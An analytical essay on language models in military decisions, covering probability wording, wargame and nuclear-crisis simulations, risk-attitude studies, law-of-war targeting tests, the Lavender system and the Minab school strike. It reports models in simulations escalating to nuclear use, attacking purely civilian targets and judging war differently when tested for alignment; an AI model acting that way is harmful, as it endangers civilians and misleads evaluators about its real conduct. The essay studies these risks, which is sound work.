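Suppose a commander can move aircraft away from a base that may come under missile attack. Moving them costs 65 units, and leaving them there during an attack would cost 100. If moving them prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile on average when

p × 100 > 65

or when the probability of attack, *p*, is above 65%.

Suppose an intelligence report calls an attack "likely". The commander takes this to mean 60% and leaves the aircraft where they are, while a model interprets it as 75% and recommends moving them. The gap is as large as the one Tang and colleagues found for this word. Both readings are correct under ICD 203, which defines "likely" as 55% to 80%, so the official definition can't settle the disagreement.

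If the analyst meant 75%, staying loses 75 units on average, 10 more than moving. If the analyst meant 60%, moving loses 5 more than staying. The average loss added by a misreading can't exceed the gap between the readings multiplied by the loss at stake, so here it is at most 15 units. That is modest for aircraft, but a unit could stand for many lives. Many decisions wouldn't be affected. For example, if moving lost only 10 units, it would be better under either reading.

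The simplest solution is for the analyst to write the number beside the word. Duan and colleagues propose another, which is to learn what each word is worth when a particular model uses it. Their method, VOCAL, collects a model's answers to questions with known answers and finds the value *c* for each word that makes

loss = −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c)

as small as possible, where *p* is the share of answers with that word that were correct. For a word used alone, the best value is c = p. If 90 of the 100 answers a model calls "likely" are right, its "likely" is worth 0.9. The full method also averages the values when an answer contains several such words, and keeps the values of similar words close together.

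This measures how often the model is right when it uses a word, which can differ from the number it would give if asked what the word means. That rate may also vary by subject. Duan and colleagues used questions from mathematics, science and medicine, where correct answers are plentiful. Intelligence agencies have far fewer forecasts whose outcomes are known, and a rate learned from school mathematics may not hold for forecasts of missile attacks.

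### Models and experts in a wargame

In a wargame, people play leaders or commanders in an invented crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, a US carrier group faced Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and later a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players advised the president, choosing from 21 actions over two moves.

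GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts less well. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more inclined than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically, but they were not more aggressive in every respect, since all three models were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon.

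Adding the president's orders to the prompt made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. The orders were to protect US service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order, and GPT-3.5 may have given most weight to the first. Having a model write longer discussions between the players also led to more aggressive choices. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the prompt described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath.

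These models are now old, and current ones may not share their failure to play different characters. The study is still useful because it gave models and experts the same choices, which the newer nuclear simulations did not do.

### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full strategic nuclear war. The models were given only verbal descriptions of the options, not the scale on which Payne ranked them. On that scale, the use of tactical nuclear weapons began at 450 and full strategic nuclear war was 1,000.

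At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

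Some of this escalation was accidental. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, so the other figures may also somewhat overstate how far the models chose to escalate.

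Human strategists have traditionally put the firebreak, the line leaders are most reluctant to cross, before any use of nuclear weapons. Payne concludes that models put it later, apparently between limited nuclear use and all-out war. This is the closest any of the military studies comes to finding a shifted category boundary.

However, Payne reports that all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a change in kind. So they seem to make the same distinction people do but give it less weight than people do, a difference that resembles the one in the trust study.

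Payne's game had no human players. He compared the models' play with strategic writing and with the record since 1945, when leaders faced real consequences. Human players might also use nuclear weapons more readily in a game that somebody has to win, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the nuclear use is peculiar to models.

Another test found much lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

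A game offers many more opportunities than a single question. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and with two players that makes about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

1 − (1 − 0.019)³¹ ≈ 0.45

The number of turns could account for much, but not all, of the difference between the studies. Payne's players also reacted to each other, and his scenarios often gave them strong reasons to act quickly.

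### Categories, risk attitude or the prompt

A model might recommend escalation because it classifies the situation differently from a person, because it is more willing to take risks, or because of how someone asked the question. The last explanation has the strongest evidence.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline scenarios differed in other ways too, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues changed one thing at a time and found that adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices in three of the eight models. Seven models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be reasonable, since countries have different forces and doctrines, but Jensen and colleagues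 say they can't judge this from their design.

The models often answered the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that chose its most common option 85% of the time would give five identical answers about as often (44%), so the answers weren't random. But a planner who asks only once could get a less common answer and take it as typical of the model.

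The language of the prompt can also affect which move a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models read the same nine rounds of a crisis between two invented countries and chose the next move. Only the language varied, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. According to *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), models also change their judgments about war when tested for alignment, so test results may not reflect how they behave in actual use.

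To study attitudes to risk, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated how dangerous a situation seems from what someone does about it. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone through wind, sorted patients by urgency and invested money. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels, from cautious to aggressive. They then fitted a curve *E(x)* for the decision expected at each level of perceived danger *x*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The risk attitude is the area under the curve:

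attitude = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A higher number means bolder decisions at the same perceived danger.

Suppose two advisers watch a boat approach a warship. If one rates the danger at 80 and the other at 40, they see the situation differently, perhaps because one classes the boat as a militia vessel and the other as a fishing boat. If both say 80 but recommend different actions, they probably differ in their attitude to risk. Separating these two sources of disagreement would be very useful in a military study, but researchers would first have to decide which action is cautious, since firing early might protect the ship and also start a war.

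Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task correlated only weakly with the orders in the other two (0.33, not significant), so the evidence for a general risk attitude is moderate. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's, which may be partly because there were only six models. If attitudes followed a bell curve, six people picked at random would, on average, cover only about half the range of a hundred people.

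None of the tasks involved combat. University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026) describes a related paper from the same group, funded largely by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and motivated partly by the use of AI in war. The paper found that models' attitudes changed significantly after training on human feedback, and that experts who read records of the models' decisions often misjudged how much risk a model would take. Sun and colleagues caution that behaviour alone can't show whether a model's attitude comes from its training text, its design or its later training.

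Differences in risk attitude may be shrinking. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that leading 2026 models tend to be more stable, more consistent and closer to risk-neutral than older ones, because they calculate expected values more often. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral adviser would recommend moving the aircraft whenever the probability of attack was above 65%. Such an adviser is easier to predict, but it would still give the wrong advice if it read "likely" as 75% when the analyst meant 60%.

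No published study appears to link the categories inside a language model to a military decision. These experiments examined only the models' answers, which can differ from their internal groupings. To test whether a category affects a model's advice, researchers could ask the model to classify the approaching boat, then tell it the correct class and see whether its advice changes. With an open model, they could also switch off the features that separate fishing boats from militia vessels.

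### The legal categories of targets

In the law of war, the category of a person or object largely decides whether an attack is allowed. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian. Even when the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

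A school is therefore normally a civilian object. It can become a military objective if fighters shoot from it, and it can regain its protection when they leave. The building looks the same throughout, so a system that classifies buildings by appearance would miss the change. Classifying the school correctly requires up-to-date information about how people are using it.

Civilians, meaning people who don't belong to the armed forces, can also lose their protection, but only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Red Cross's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) says an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Driving ammunition to a firing position at the front would count, unlike driving it from a factory to a port. If there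 is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat them as one.

Lawyers disagree about some of these boundaries, just as people disagree about everyday categories. Under the Red Cross guidance, a member of an armed group who has only a political or administrative job remains a civilian. The US Defense Department doesn't accept important parts of that guidance. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, although both accept that attackers must distinguish between military and civilian targets.

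Tests of language models on these rules are recent and fairly limited. Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested models on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules in *ARMOR 2025* and reported critical gaps. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), models chose targets over 14 turns of a simulated conflict. Llama 3.1 attacked purely civilian targets an average of 3.47 times per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 times and Gemini 2.5 0.90 times. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 overlap considerably, so their order could be due to chance.

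These counts don't show why the models attacked. A model might misclassify a civilian site as military, or it might recognise the site as civilian and break the rule by attacking it anyway. Asking the model to classify each site before choosing a target would help to distinguish between these two causes.

*WARBENCH* (2026) found that models make their best decisions in conventional wars between states and do much worse in cities, where it is often hard to tell who is a combatant. It suggests this is because their training text contains so much about wars between regular armies. That is plausible, but such wars may also be easier for people, and comparing types of war can't show whether the training text or the difficulty of the decisions explains the gap.

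### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

Press accounts of Israel's Lavender system, which isn't a language model, show what can happen when the people who train a system use a loose category. *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspects.

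One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The source thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians, because it learned to look for people who communicated like those workers. Another source said the number of suspects depended on where officers set the threshold, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence staff.

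The Israeli military disputed the account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources.

According to the report, a manual check of several hundred people found that Lavender was right about their links to Hamas 90% of the time. Such a check can't show whether the people linked to Hamas are lawful targets. Suppose a system marks 1,000 people as operatives and reviewers agree that 900 are linked to the group. If 100 of those 900 are civil defence workers whom the law protects, the system still scores 90%, but at most 80% of the people on its list are lawful targets.

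If the account is accurate, people chose the loose label and the system reproduced it. This is a different problem from a model forming its own categories, and it would remain even if the system's labels perfectly matched those of the people who trained it.

### The strike on the school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The United States was using Maven, Palantir's AI-supported targeting system, to help it strike targets very quickly. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

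The software's role in the strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

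Nothing published so far shows that a model's categories caused the strike. If a record wrongly lists a school as a military site, a person and a model that rely on it can make the same mistake even if they have the same category of "school". To show a difference in categories, investigators would need evidence that the system had current information and still classified the building differently from a competent analyst.

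### Shared vocabularies and human review

A fixed vocabulary can prevent some misunderstandings. Someone could put the ICD 203 table in a model's prompt and require the model to use only those terms, with a number beside each. Petridis and colleagues asked about the words without supplying such definitions, so they didn't test how well models would follow the scale, though this would be fairly easy to do. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries.

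But two officers can accept the same definition of direct participation and still disagree about whether it covers a man who stores weapons in his house. A fixed vocabulary can also hide a disagreement, as when both readers of "likely" follow ICD 203 but reach opposite decisions. If the official label is too broad, as the sources say "operative" was, using it consistently spreads the error.

Human review can catch such errors if reviewers have the time and information to reconsider the category. According to the Lavender report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker.

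People may also review only the final decision. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that models could still shape the assessments and options that reach those people. If a model leaves out an option, a leader might never consider it, however carefully they choose among the rest.

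Reviewers would be more independent if they classified some cases from the original evidence before seeing the system's label. A second person could classify the same cases. If the reviewers agree with each other but not with the system, its categories or data need investigation. If they disagree with each other, the category's definition may be too vague to use for targeting.
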